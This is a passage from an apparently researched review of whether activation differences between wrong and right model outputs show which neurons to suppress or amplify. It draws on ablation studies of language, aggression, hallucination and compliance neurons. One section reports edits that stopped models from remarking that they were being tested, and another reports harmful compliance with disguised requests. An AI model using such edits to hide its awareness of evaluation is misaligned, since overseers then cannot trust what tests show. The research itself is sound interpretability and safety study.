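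Suppose half the questions are about history and half about science, and the model gets 80% of the history questions wrong but only 20% of the science questions. A neuron whose activation is 1 on every history question and 0 on every science question averages 0.8 on wrong outputs and 0.2 on right ones. Its δ is +0.6, even though its activation is the same for right and wrong answers within each subject.

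*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) reports this kind of pattern in datasets used to predict factual errors. On one of them, Llama 3 8B's success rates in many subject areas were skewed towards 0 or 1. The form of a question also affects the success rate, since guessing gets at least half of two-option questions right but almost no open-ended ones. Some answer keys are incomplete. One lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so other correct answers count as errors.

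To separate the model's knowledge from information about the question, Seo and colleagues estimate how well the latter alone would predict errors and subtract this from the full predictor's score. They conclude that existing predictors rely heavily on the question. The remainder is an estimate because the subtraction assumes that the contributions of the two sources roughly add. A researcher computing δ can make a similar correction by comparing right and wrong outputs only within the same subject and question type, but any remaining difference in difficulty within those groups will still affect the result.

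Recording on the answer tokens allows a stricter comparison. A researcher can sample the same question 20 times and compare the wrong answers with the right ones, so the question's subject, wording and difficulty cannot produce a difference. Seo and colleagues avoid recording on these tokens because the unit then also responds to the answer itself, and a predictor may succeed by relying on the answer's content instead of a signal of the model's knowledge.

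The objection is particularly strong for the first token on which the samples differ. All 20 runs have the same activations until the sampler picks different tokens, so the earliest difference in activations must be an effect of the text. With the prompt fixed, the sampler's choice works like the randomly assigned stimulus in Weichwald and colleagues' analysis. The difference in means is therefore good evidence that the text affects the unit, rather than the other way round.

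The unit may still affect what the model writes next. After writing "Lyon" where "Paris" would be right, the model must represent Lyon internally to finish the sentence. A unit active at this point could help elaborate the error or lead to a correction. Weichwald and colleagues handle sequences like this by giving every variable a time, so that a stimulus affects brain activity, the activity affects a response, and the response becomes the next stimulus. A single label on a whole answer covers all these steps together.

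The same dilemma arises at each later token. If two runs have the same text so far, their activations are the same and there is nothing to compare. If the text differs, the unit may only be responding to that difference. Gao and colleagues' comparison of answer tokens has both problems, because their consistently right and consistently wrong answers came from different questions and they recorded activations while the model was giving those answers.

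### When recordings leave the effect open

More data does not always resolve the ambiguity. Return to the unit with $a=u$ and consider the family of scores

$$F_t=u+t\,(u-a)$$

where $t$ is any number. Setting $t$ to −1 gives $F=a$, in which the unit causes the wrong output. Setting it to 0 gives $F=u$, in which it has no effect, and setting it to 1 gives $F=2u-a$, in which it works against the wrong output. On every recorded output $u$ and $a$ are equal, so the term containing $t$ disappears. All the scores in the family are therefore 1 on wrong outputs and 0 on right ones. But zeroing the unit on a wrong output changes the score from 1 to $1+t$. The recordings contain no information about $t$, so they are compatible with any effect at all.

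Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this, their Proposition 1. They define the effect of an edit as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)\big]$$

Here $H$ contains a layer's activations at every token after the first, and $\Delta(H)$ is the edit on a given prompt. The expression is the first-order effect described above, averaged over prompts.

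The span of the observed variation consists of all linear combinations of the differences between pairs of activation vectors in the data. In the example, $u$ and $a$ always change together, so the span is a single line, and a change in $a$ alone lies outside it.

If the average edit lies even partly outside the span, its effect could be any real number (Proposition 1). For each possible value, some function matches every recorded pair of activations and scores and gives the edit that effect. The recordings therefore cannot determine the size or sign of the effect, and neither can any statistic computed from them, including mean differences, correlations, rank tests and probe weights.

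The proof assumes that researchers have not already excluded these alternative functions. Adding any linear function to a candidate for $F$ must give another candidate. The only other conditions are that the functions are smooth and certain averages are finite. Anyone with the model's weights can exclude the alternatives by computing the gradient of the actual $F$. Proposition 1 therefore limits only what researchers can learn from recordings.

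Whether an edit leaves the span of the observed variation depends partly on the number of prompts, because the activations from $n$ prompts vary along at most $n-1$ dimensions. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length, and no group used for evaluation had more than 11 prompts. The observed variation within each group therefore covered at most 10 dimensions out of thousands, and typical steering edits lay almost entirely outside it.

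If there is enough data and the activations vary in every direction, the span is the whole space and the proposition no longer applies. Researchers could then in principle estimate the effect from recordings by fitting $F$ to all the activations. One unit's difference in means would still not be enough, because it does not use the other units' activations.

A difference vector over all the recorded activations is the difference between two averages of recorded vectors, so it always lies inside the span. This agrees with the earlier result that subtracting δ from every unit must lower a linear $F$. An edit to a single neuron keeps only one coordinate of that vector, and the result usually lies outside the span.

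### Why a slope across outputs can mispredict an edit

Recordings can also give a numerical prediction, which researchers can compare with the true first-order effect. Fit a straight line to $F$ against a unit's activation across many prompts, then multiply its slope by the average edit. If the line predicts a wrong-or-right label, coded as 1 or 0, the slope is

$$\beta=\frac{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{\operatorname{Var}(a)}\,\delta$$

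The factor in front of δ is positive, so β and δ have the same sign. Anything that makes the slope misleading about direction therefore also affects the direction rule. Theorem 1 of Guo and colleagues splits the gap between the slope's prediction and the first-order effect into exactly three parts.

One part, called the Stein residual, arises because $F$ may be curved. The line measures how $F$ changes between observed outputs, while the gradient measures how it changes around each one. For example, if $F=a^3$ and the activation $a$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the line has a slope of 1, but the gradient is 3 at both points.

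A small change to the function makes the signs disagree. Let $F=a^3-2a$, with wrong outputs at $a=-1$ and right ones at $a=1$. $F$ is 1 on wrong outputs and −1 on right ones, so the line through the two points slopes down, and the direction rule is to raise the activation on wrong outputs. But the gradient at both points is +1, so raising the activation slightly increases $F$, and the rule fails. The rule works for a larger edit that raises the activation all the way to 1, which lowers $F$ to −1. The Stein residual is zero if $F$ is linear or if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution.

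The omitted-variable term arises because other units change along with the measured unit, while the edit changes only that unit. This is the problem in two of the four structures. When $F=2u-a$ and $a=u$, the line has a slope of +1, but the gradient with respect to $a$ is −1. They differ by 2, the coefficient of $u$, because the slope includes the effect of $u$ as well as that of $a$.

The same term appears when researchers measure a unit at one token and edit it at others. A latent that is never active at the last prompt token has a δ of zero there, so a line fitted at that token would predict no effect from zeroing it. Zeroing it throughout the prompt could still have a large effect.

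The last part, the edit–gradient covariance, arises when the edit is larger on prompts where $F$ is more sensitive to the unit. It is zero when steering with a fixed vector, which changes the activation by the same amount on every prompt, but zeroing a unit changes its activation by different amounts on different prompts. If a latent is active on only a few prompts, the covariance can be larger than the effect calculated from its average activation and average gradient, and it can have either sign.

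Guo and colleagues give an example in which $F=a^2/4$ and the activation $a$ is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the rest. A line fitted to these points has a slope of ½. Zeroing the unit changes the activation by −1 on average, so the line predicts a change in $F$ of −½, while the first-order effect calculated from the gradient is −1. The actual average change is −½, because $F$ falls from 1 to 0 on half the prompts and stays at 0 on the rest. The line is therefore correct in this example, and the gradient overstates the change by a factor of two. In their experiments, gradients predicted the results of interventions much better than fitted lines did, but a gradient is reliable only for small edits.

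### Probe weights and mean differences

Some of the methods described earlier select neurons by the sign of a probe weight instead of by δ. The two can disagree. Let $s$ be +1 on wrong outputs and −1 on right ones, and let $n$ be noise that has nothing to do with the label. Two units have activations

$$a_1=s+n,\qquad a_2=0.2\,s+n$$

The noise averages out, so δ is 2 for the first unit and 0.4 for the second. Both are more active on wrong outputs. But a probe can recover the label perfectly by cancelling the noise:

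$$s=1.25\,a_1-1.25\,a_2$$

The second unit, $a_2$, gets a negative probe weight because it mostly measures $n$, and subtracting it removes $n$ from the first unit. Applying the direction rule to δ would suppress $a_2$, while applying it to the probe weight would amplify $a_2$.

The disagreement can also occur when the units share only part of their noise. If the activations have the same covariance matrix Σ under both labels, the weights of the standard linear classifier are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. Suppose each unit also has independent noise of equal variance. The second unit's weight stays negative until that variance exceeds four times the variance of the shared noise.

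*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem in brain recordings. In one example, the first channel records a signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the disturbance. The best classifier gives them weights of 1 and −1, although the second channel contains none of the signal. In another example, the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one. Using both channels raises the correlation with the label to 0.92, from 0.83 with the informative channel alone.

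Statisticians use the term "suppressor variable" for an input that helps a model even though it does not predict the outcome by itself. The term is unrelated to suppressing a neuron. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure does depend on age. A model may need age to correct the blood pressure reading, so it gives age a weight even though age does not predict the disease by itself. According to *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), the problem also affects common methods for explaining machine learning predictions.

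Haufe and colleagues showed how to convert a classifier's weights into an activation pattern, which gives the strength and sign of the signal in each channel. For a single output, *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) writes the conversion as the covariance matrix of the inputs times the weights:

$$\text{pattern}=\operatorname{Cov}(x,x)\,\theta$$

For the two units above, this gives 1 and 0.2, the amounts of $s$ they contain. The mean differences, 2 and 0.4, are in the same proportion. In a two-class problem of this kind, the activation pattern equals the difference in means up to a constant factor.

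Haufe and colleagues introduce the problem with a hypothetical surgeon who uses classifier weights to decide where to cut and may remove the wrong tissue as a result. Their correction shows where the signal is present, but not what would happen if someone removed it. Where the second unit's contribution $a_2$ is positive, suppressing it raises $F$ if the later layers compute $F=a_1-a_2$, but lowers $F$ if they compute $F=a_1+a_2$. Both scores are higher on wrong outputs, and neither δ nor the probe weight distinguishes between them, because δ and the weight depend only on the activations and the labels.

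Together, δ and a probe can rule out a unit as a direct cause of the response. Weichwald and colleagues show that this holds when the unit's activation differs between responses but adds nothing to the prediction once all the other measured units are known. The unit could still act through one of the others. A weight of zero in a sparse probe is weaker evidence, because the penalty may have dropped one of two similar inputs. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) also describe this problem for brain recordings in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*.

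Better data can improve the difference in means. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, note that the method finds the direction in which activations change with a concept only if other factors are controlled. To find the direction for an image's background, they placed the same 64 birds on both land and water and averaged the differences within each pair, so the birds could not affect the result. When they trained an image model not to rely on the background, this direction worked better than the probes they tested. A model's own errors are harder to pair this way. Two samples from the same prompt are perfectly matched, but their activations are identical until the answers diverge.

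### Assumptions that would make the rule valid

For one unit and a linear score, the missing information fits in a single equation. Write $F=\gamma a+r$, where γ is the unit's gradient and $r$ is the contribution of everything else. Let $D$ be the average of $F$ on wrong outputs minus its average on right ones, and let $\delta_r$ be the same difference for $r$. Then $D=\gamma\delta+\delta_r$, so

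$$\gamma=\frac{D-\delta_r}{\delta}$$

The direction rule is right when γ and δ have the same sign, which requires $\delta_r$, the part of the difference in $F$ due to the rest of the model, to be smaller than the whole difference $D$. When $F=2u$, the rest of the model accounts for the whole difference and γ is 0. When $F=2u-a$, $D$ is 1 but $\delta_r$ is 2, so γ is −1.

The simplest sufficient assumption is that $\delta_r$ is zero, meaning that all other influences on $F$ are the same on average under both labels. Random assignment would achieve this in an experiment. With recorded outputs, a researcher would have to match right and wrong cases on everything else that affects $F$, which is rarely plausible because thousands of units respond to the same text.

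The activation must also come before the text that $F$ scores. If $F$ is curved, the gradient must keep the same sign across the inputs and over the whole range of the edit. Epidemiologists call a similar condition monotonicity. According to the epidemiology guide *Causal Diagrams*, an arrow from one variable to another can have a positive sign only if increasing the first never shifts the second downwards, whatever the values of the second's other causes. A path's sign is the product of the signs of its arrows, and is undefined if any arrow lacks one. A neuron that makes an error more likely on some questions and less likely on others has no sign in this sense, so neither suppressing nor amplifying it is right for all of them.

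Under certain assumptions, an association can establish the direction of an effect. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* cites a result that, for binary variables measured with error, a positive association implies a positive effect if the measurement errors are uncorrelated and the effect is monotonic. This result only addresses measurement error, so researchers would still need to rule out a shared cause.

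Knowing a shared cause can sometimes make the sign of δ informative. Suppose hard questions increase both a unit's activation and the chance of an error. This pushes δ upwards, so question difficulty alone could explain a positive δ but not a negative one. If the relationships are monotonic and there is no other shared cause, a unit that is less active on wrong outputs must make errors less likely, and amplifying it would be the right choice.

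## Experiments on units that respond to a class, a language or a way of speaking

Researchers can't confirm these assumptions from averages alone, so they have to change the units and measure the effect. Much of the early work used image classifiers, in which some neurons respond almost exclusively to pictures of one category, such as cats. DeepMind (2018) noted that researchers had studied these "cat neurons" extensively without knowing whether they mattered more than the many neurons that are harder to interpret.

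### Class selectivity in image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured a unit's preference for one class with a selectivity index:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class it responds to most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average on all other classes. Activations in these networks were never negative, so the index runs from 0, for a unit with the same average on every class, to 1, for a unit that is active on only one class. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. With two labels, the index is the absolute value of δ divided by the sum of the two averages.

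The researchers set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's loss on test images rose. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to raise the loss less than removing unselective ones. Most of the negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship.

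This is weak evidence against the direction rule, because the researchers measured the loss over all classes together, while the rule predicts only that silencing a cat neuron makes the network less likely to output "cat". Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues that comes closer to testing this. Silencing the ten units in one layer of an image classifier that were most informative about a type of scene reduced detection of that scene by more than 40% on average.

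Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, point out that in Zhou and colleagues' results, the class that lost accuracy was not always the one the silenced unit preferred, and accuracy on other classes often rose enough to leave overall accuracy unchanged. Silencing a unit can therefore have a large effect on accuracy for one class and almost none on overall accuracy.

### Removing many units, and training without selectivity

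Removing one unit also has little effect if others carry the same information. Amjad and colleagues therefore removed neurons cumulatively, starting from either end of a ranking. They ranked neurons by three measures: entropy (here, how much a neuron's activation varies between inputs), mutual information (how much the activation reduces uncertainty about the class), and a version of selectivity.

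When they ranked all the neurons in a network together, their results agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues. In networks trained on handwritten digits, removing the neurons with the least information about the class did more damage than removing random ones. But when they ranked each layer separately, removing the most informative neurons generally did the most damage, at least in networks whose activation function sets negative inputs to zero. The results were less clear for other activation functions and for some training methods.

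The reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within each group disappears or changes direction when the groups are pooled. Neurons in deeper layers carried more information about the class, but many duplicated one another, so the network could lose them with little harm. Early neurons each carried less information, but everything after them depended on them. Ranking a language model's neurons by the size of δ across all layers may run into the same problem.

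Duplication could be extensive. In the fourth hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, 100 of the highest-ranked neurons were enough for full accuracy, yet the researchers had to remove about 250 before the network could no longer classify. Silencing 50 of those neurons might have had no effect, even though the layer as a whole was essential.

Amjad and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which neurons are informative only in combination. Suppose two neurons are each either on or off, and the class is "yes" when exactly one of them is on. If all four combinations are equally common, each neuron is on half the time under both labels, so each has a δ of zero even though the pair determines the class.

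Leavitt and Morcos objected to single-unit ablation as a test of whether selectivity matters, because ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it. They instead added the units' average selectivity to the training loss, with a weight that could penalise or reward it. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of a standard photograph collection, a moderate penalty lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength they tried, to about 25% at the strongest.

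A network could in principle evade the penalty by spreading the same selectivity over combinations of units. But the most selective combination the researchers could find in each layer also became less selective, except in the last layers. So image classifiers don't need much class selectivity to work well. That result concerns what training requires, and it leaves open what a selective unit does in an ordinary network that has already learned to use it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), a review from the same year, also treats the question as open and describes the cumulative ablations as evidence that selectivity is "mildly beneficial".

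### Neurons that respond to noise in radar images

Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, compare several ways of choosing units within one model, which receives a quarter of a satellite radar image and reconstructs the rest. Radar images contain speckle, a grainy interference pattern that makes the reconstruction worse. The researchers generated the scenes themselves, so they could run the model on a clean and a speckled version of the same scene, then replace chosen activations in the speckled run with their values from the clean one.

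Thirty-six neurons responded more strongly to speckle than to similar-looking patterns, even when most of the image was hidden. Returning these neurons to their clean values made the reconstruction slightly worse, recovering −2.5% of the accuracy lost to speckle, where accuracy is the correlation between the reconstruction and the true scene. If the neurons caused the damage, returning them to their clean values should have improved the reconstruction.

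The researchers also ranked neurons in the model's first MLP by the first-order effect of restoring them (the change in activation times the gradient). On new scenes, restoring the top 64 recovered 44.1% of the loss, and none of these was among the 36 selective neurons. When the selective neurons were held at their speckled values, restoring the 64 still gave 96.5% of that improvement.

The size of a neuron's change between the clean and speckled runs, which Singh and Krishna call sensitivity, is closer to the direction rule's |δ| than selectivity is. A neuron that responds more to speckle than to other patterns may still change only a little when speckle is added to a scene. Restoring the 64 most sensitive neurons in the first MLP recovered 29.1%, compared with 44.7% for the gradient ranking on the same scenes and between 0.2% and 5.1% for random sets. A large activation difference was therefore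 a useful guide to which neurons to restore, but the gradient was a better one.

The selective neurons may have done poorly partly because 33 of the 36 were outside the first MLP, where restoration worked best. But a comparison of equal numbers of neurons in deeper layers gave 18.8% for the gradient ranking and −3.1% for selectivity.

The result also depended on which activations were put back. Clean activations from the same scene recovered 44.4%. Clean activations from a different scene, scaled so that the edit was the same size, made the reconstruction worse (−20.2% recovery). The useful neurons carried details of the specific scene, which averaging over many clean scenes would have erased.

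### Neurons for particular languages

Researchers can label a language model's output by something anyone can check by reading it, such as its language. Rahmanisa and colleagues tested the low-entropy neurons described earlier, which are each active mostly in one or a few languages. They gave three small models unfinished factual sentences in Indonesian and compared the probability of the right answer in Indonesian with that of the same answer in another language. Their score is the share of sentences on which an edit made the other-language answer more likely relative to the Indonesian one. An edit with no systematic effect would score about 50%.

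Amplification, which replaced each neuron's activation with its highest sentence average in the target language, shifted the balance towards that language on 96% to 99% of sentences, depending on the model. (These are averages over the 14 target languages; the published averages are lower because they include a zero for Indonesian itself.) The main exception was Malay, which is so close to Indonesian that the models may hardly distinguish the two.

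Suppression was much less consistent. If it worked as well as amplification, the score would be close to 0%. Zeroing the neurons gave average scores of 44% to 45%, with 0% for Tamil, about 1% or less for Thai, and 60% to 89% for French, Italian and Portuguese. For these European languages, as for English, zeroing a language's own neurons usually made that language more likely relative to Indonesian.

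This need not mean that the neurons work against their language. Zero may be above their resting level, as with the English neurons described earlier. Setting them to their 10th percentile instead lowered the scores for French, Italian and Portuguese to between 4% and 39%. Zeroing may also harm the Indonesian answer more than the other one, since the score only measures how the two compare.

In their translation tests on one 7-billion-parameter model, amplifying French neurons appears to have changed which language the model wrote, without making it better at translating. The edit raised the model's English-to-French score by 24.7 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. The starting score was only 0.3 because the prompt asked for a translation into "the target language" without naming it. When the prompt named French, the score started at 30.5 and the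 same edit lowered it by 1.4 points.

In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in 21 languages, and tried to make it answer in a different language. To amplify the target language, they took each of its neurons and added the neuron's average activation in that language to its current value. To suppress the language of the question, they set its neurons to zero or to a small negative number. A separate program identified the language of the finished answer.

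With the largest set of neurons tested, amplification alone produced an answer in the intended language 43.3% of the time. Adding suppression raised this to 55.4%, so both halves of the direction rule contributed. Suppression improved other edits by a similar amount, including steering with a difference in means, which rose from 37.5% to 51.2%. But the experiments mainly compared kinds of edit rather than selected neurons with random ones, so these figures don't show how much of the gain from suppression comes from the choice of neurons.

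Suppressing one language's neurons does not determine which language the model uses instead. When Gurgurov and colleagues silenced the English neurons and asked questions in English, the model switched to Spanish, French or Russian in a few cases. After they silenced the French neurons as well, it switched mostly to Russian. Some answers still came out in English. Suppression can reduce the use of one language, but a researcher who wants the model to write in a particular language has to amplify that language's neurons.

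### Neurons for aggressive text

In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2025), Lee, Jang and colleagues applied the entropy measure from the language studies to a way of speaking. They generated a million aggressive texts and a million friendly ones, recorded how often each neuron was active while a model read them, and selected the neurons with the lowest entropy. They then silenced or activated between 1% and 10% of the neurons and measured the share of aggressive answers.

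At most, the edits raised the rate from 3% to 36% in Qwen 2.5 7B, from 8% to 19% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 5% to 15% in Mistral 7B and from 1% to 5% in Phi-3.5 mini. These are the highest rates from many combinations of edit, layer group and number of neurons, so they overstate what a typical edit did. In Llama's lower layers, for example, the highest rate was 17%, but the average over all combinations was 8%, the same as with no edit.

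These results provide little evidence about whether the sign of the difference gives the right direction. A neuron that is active almost only on friendly text has the same low entropy as one that is active almost only on aggressive text, but the rule would treat them in opposite ways. Lee and colleagues report that the increase depended on whether they silenced or activated neurons, and that it did not grow steadily with the number they changed. They also compare these rates with those of the unedited model, rather than with the rates after changing random neurons. A comparison with random neurons matters here because these models had been trained not to give aggressive answers, and general damage could weaken the effect of that training without any of the chosen neurons being responsible for aggression.

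### Statements about being tested

The study by Feng and colleagues has a stricter control. The researchers used another model to find sentences in which each of four models wrote, during its reasoning, that it was being tested. For each of the four, they then ranked neurons by |d| between those sentences and the rest of the same texts.

They then fixed the top-ranked neurons, whatever the sign of d, at their averages on the other sentences. They did this at every token of the prompt and answer. Before the edit, 12.6% to 51.8% of outputs mentioned being tested, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Fixing 5,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, reduced this to at most 1.4% in every case.

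The researchers drew the random neurons from the same layers in the same numbers, excluding the 50,000 neurons with the largest |d|. They fixed each of these neurons at its own average on the other sentences too. This had little effect on the rate of remarks, so the drop does not come simply from holding thousands of neurons constant. Matching the layers also guards against the problem that Amjad and colleagues found with rankings across a whole network.

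Mean replacement can suppress some neurons and amplify others because it sets each neuron to its own reference value. Suppose one neuron averages 0.9 in sentences about being tested and 0.4 elsewhere, while another averages 0.3 in those sentences and 1.1 elsewhere. In sentences about being tested, fixing them at 0.4 and 1.1 lowers the first by 0.5 on average and raises the second by 0.8. Halving both would lower the second as well, moving it further from 1.1.

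Fixing units at their average activations can do more damage than zeroing them, as Morcos and colleagues found in their convolutional networks. This is likely because the units were often exactly zero, so they seldom took their average value.

Feng and colleagues also provide some direct evidence about the sign of d for individual neurons. They took 20 neurons with extreme values of d and calculated which tokens each one promotes when its activation shifts as it does in sentences about being tested. For nine of them, at least half of the top ten tokens were related to testing. Some of these nine have negative d. Their output vectors suppress words such as "test" when the neurons are active, so lower activity makes those words more likely. In all nine, the sign of d matches the neuron's direct effect on the wording, as the direction rule requires.

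About five of the 20 had no clear theme, and the calculation leaves out any effect through later layers. The main result also doesn't show that all 5,000 neurons made the remark more likely. As with subtracting δ from a whole layer, the edit can have the intended effect overall even if changing some of the neurons has the opposite effect. Mean replacement both shifts each neuron's average activation and removes its variation, so an edit that only subtracted δ would show which of these matters.

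The edit stopped most remarks from appearing at all, so it must have acted before their first words were written. This makes it less of a problem that many of the recorded activations come after the model has started a remark and could be responses to its first few words. Editing neurons selected from QwQ-32B's reasoning on one set of prompts also suppressed the remarks on two other sets.

The edit did not seem to make the models less capable. QwQ-32B answered 66.8% of difficult science questions correctly with 5,000 neurons fixed, compared with 66.0% before, though the test used only 100 questions and two runs. The edit also changed how often the model declined requests, partly because the neurons' output vectors overlap with a direction that affects refusals.

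Random neurons had a much larger effect on another measure. The researchers built a probe for whether the model represents a text as a test, and applied it to prompts before any reasoning had begun. Fixing 30,000 selected neurons lowered the probe's score by 1.98. Fixing 30,000 random ones lowered it by 1.07, so more than half of the apparent effect could have come from disturbing the model.

### Does the rule work better for wording?

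There is good reason to expect activation differences to show whether to suppress or amplify a language-specific neuron, because a neuron's output vector acts directly on token scores and a label such as "French" largely determines which tokens appear. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gurgurov and colleagues found most language-specific neurons in the second half of the network, where fewer layers remain to change their effect.

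The model also takes its own output as input, so a neuron can respond to French words already in the text and promote more of them. Its activity is then both an effect and a cause of French text, and a researcher who can't separate the two may still choose correctly whether to suppress or amplify it. A neuron that responds to a wrong name, however, could just as well help correct errors as promote more of them.

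But the studies differ in much more than the kind of label:

| Study | What the label describes | Edit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | Category of an image | Zero one unit | Loss over all categories |
| Singh and Krishna | Noise in an image | Restore 36 or 64 neurons to their values in a clean run | Accuracy of the reconstruction |
| Rahmanisa and colleagues | Language of a text | Replace or zero one language's neurons | Balance between answers in two languages |
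| Gurgurov and colleagues | Language of a text | Add averages for one language, silence another | Language of the answer |
| Lee and colleagues | Aggressiveness of a text | Silence or activate 1% to 10% of neurons | Share of aggressive answers |
| Feng and colleagues | Whether a sentence mentions being tested | Fix 1,000 to 30,000 neurons at averages | Share of outputs with such a sentence |

The four language-model studies measure the labelled property itself or something very close to it, whereas the two image studies measure the network's overall performance. A unit can strongly affect the property it responds to without changing overall performance. The failures in image models may therefore be due more to the choice of outcome than to the difference between images and wording. The 40% drop in detection of a single type of scene fits this explanation.

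The studies also differ in how many units they changed. Morcos and colleagues changed one at a time, which allows duplicate units to compensate, while Feng and colleagues changed thousands. On one benchmark, fixing 1,000 neurons reduced the rate at which QwQ-32B remarked on being tested from 18.7% to 2.7%, and fixing 30,000 reduced it to 0.3%. Changing any one of those neurons alone might have had no detectable effect.

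Choosing neurons by a label about wording can also fail, since zeroing the French neurons usually made French more likely relative to Indonesian. To isolate the effect of the label, researchers would need to compare a label for an answer's wording with one for its correctness, using the same model, number of neurons and edit. They would also need to change each set of neurons' activations in both directions. If the sign of δ is informative, subtracting δ should reduce the labelled property and adding δ should increase it, while changing random neurons by similar amounts should do neither.

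## Experiments on neurons linked to factual errors

The label "wrong" puts few limits on which tokens appear in an output, unlike the label "French", because a wrong answer can be almost any name except the right one. A neuron can't make answers wrong in general just by promoting a fixed set of words, so its output vector is less useful for judging whether it causes errors.

Five studies have changed neurons linked to factual errors while a model ran, and their results conflict. All five measured each neuron's contribution with CETT or a similar measure and selected neurons that separate wrong outputs from right ones. Chen and colleagues found that suppression corrected some errors. Two other studies found almost no effect, and a fourth found that suppression made the model slightly less accurate. The fifth study, by Gao and colleagues, introduced the method that the others adapted, but it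 measured a different outcome.

### Errors and compliance

Gao and colleagues tested six models with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters. Their probes classified 70% to 84% of TriviaQA answers correctly, compared with 56% to 68% for probes that used the same number of random neurons. They then multiplied the activations of the neurons with positive weights by factors from 0 to 3.

They did not report whether this changed the number of wrong answers to factual questions. They wanted to test an explanation for such answers, which they call over-compliance: the model tries to satisfy a request even when it should object or admit that it doesn't know. If the neurons produce this tendency, changing them should also affect behaviour that has little to do with recalling facts. The researchers measured how often a model

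- answered a question with a false premise, such as one about a cat's feathers, without correcting it
- took its answer from a passage that contained false information
- changed a right answer to a wrong one after the user expressed doubt
- gave harmful help when a prompt disguised the request to get past its safety training.

Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor on all four measures. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of the factor, going from complete suppression to tripling raised compliance by roughly 7 to 9 points. But some models became less compliant at intermediate factors on false premises and harmful requests, and Gemma 3 4B's tendency to abandon right answers rose and then fell.

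Some of these effects could come from general damage to the model. A model that works less well may fail to detect a false premise, or may abandon a right answer when challenged. Gao and colleagues used random neurons as a baseline for their probes but describe no such baseline for the interventions. Damage is a less natural explanation for the improvement under suppression, which is the more interesting result. The passage test is hard to interpret because the model was instructed to answer from the passage, which arguably makes "compliance" the correct response.

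The probes also predicted errors in the base versions of the models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so that training alone does not explain what the neurons respond to. Gao and colleagues conclude that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough to control false answers while keeping the model helpful.

### Neurons for each part of a reference

Chen and colleagues measured errors directly by asking Qwen 2.5 32B for references on computer science topics and looking up each one in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. When the lookup left doubt, they used a second model with web search to decide. They labelled each part of a reference separately, so a reference could be marked as having the right title but the wrong authors. Two experts checked 200 of these labels and agreed with 93% of them.

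For each field, such as the title, the researchers averaged CETT over that field's tokens and kept neurons whose larger contributions predicted an error there. They then had the model write new references with those neurons multiplied by 0, 0.5, 2 or 4. The table shows accuracy in the field for which they had selected the neurons. (A DOI is a permanent identifier for a publication.)

| Field | Neurons | × 0 | × 0.5 | Unchanged | × 2 | × 4 | Random neurons × 0 |
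|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 82.8% | 76.5% | 76.3% | 73.2% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 78 | 23.7% | 24.2% | 17.5% | 13.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 129 | 46.5% | 44.3% | 48.5% | 40.6% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 51 | 35.1% | 41.1% | 41.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 30 | 55.2% | 57.3% | 54.6% | 47.4% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

Zeroing the title and author neurons raised accuracy in those fields by more than 6 points, but zeroing the year and venue neurons lowered accuracy in theirs by 2.0 and 6.1 points, respectively. Each condition covered at most 100 references (two citation styles, ten topics and five references per prompt), so one point is about one reference. The gain for titles is only slightly larger than its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance.

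The gain looks much larger when compared with the random control. Zeroing random neurons lowered accuracy in every field, and title accuracy fell by 16.4 points, a surprisingly large drop for at most 224 neurons out of 1.77 million. The control combines five random draws, so one or two unlucky draws could account for much of that drop. Suppressing the selected neurons gave better accuracy than the control in four fields and tied with it in the fifth. But zeroing neurons that have no effect would also give better accuracy than the control, because accuracy would stay the same instead of falling.

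### Why strong amplification is weak evidence of direction

Chen and colleagues treat the collapse under fourfold amplification as their clearest evidence that the neurons cause errors. The collapse shows that the neurons can affect the output, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they normally make errors more or less likely.

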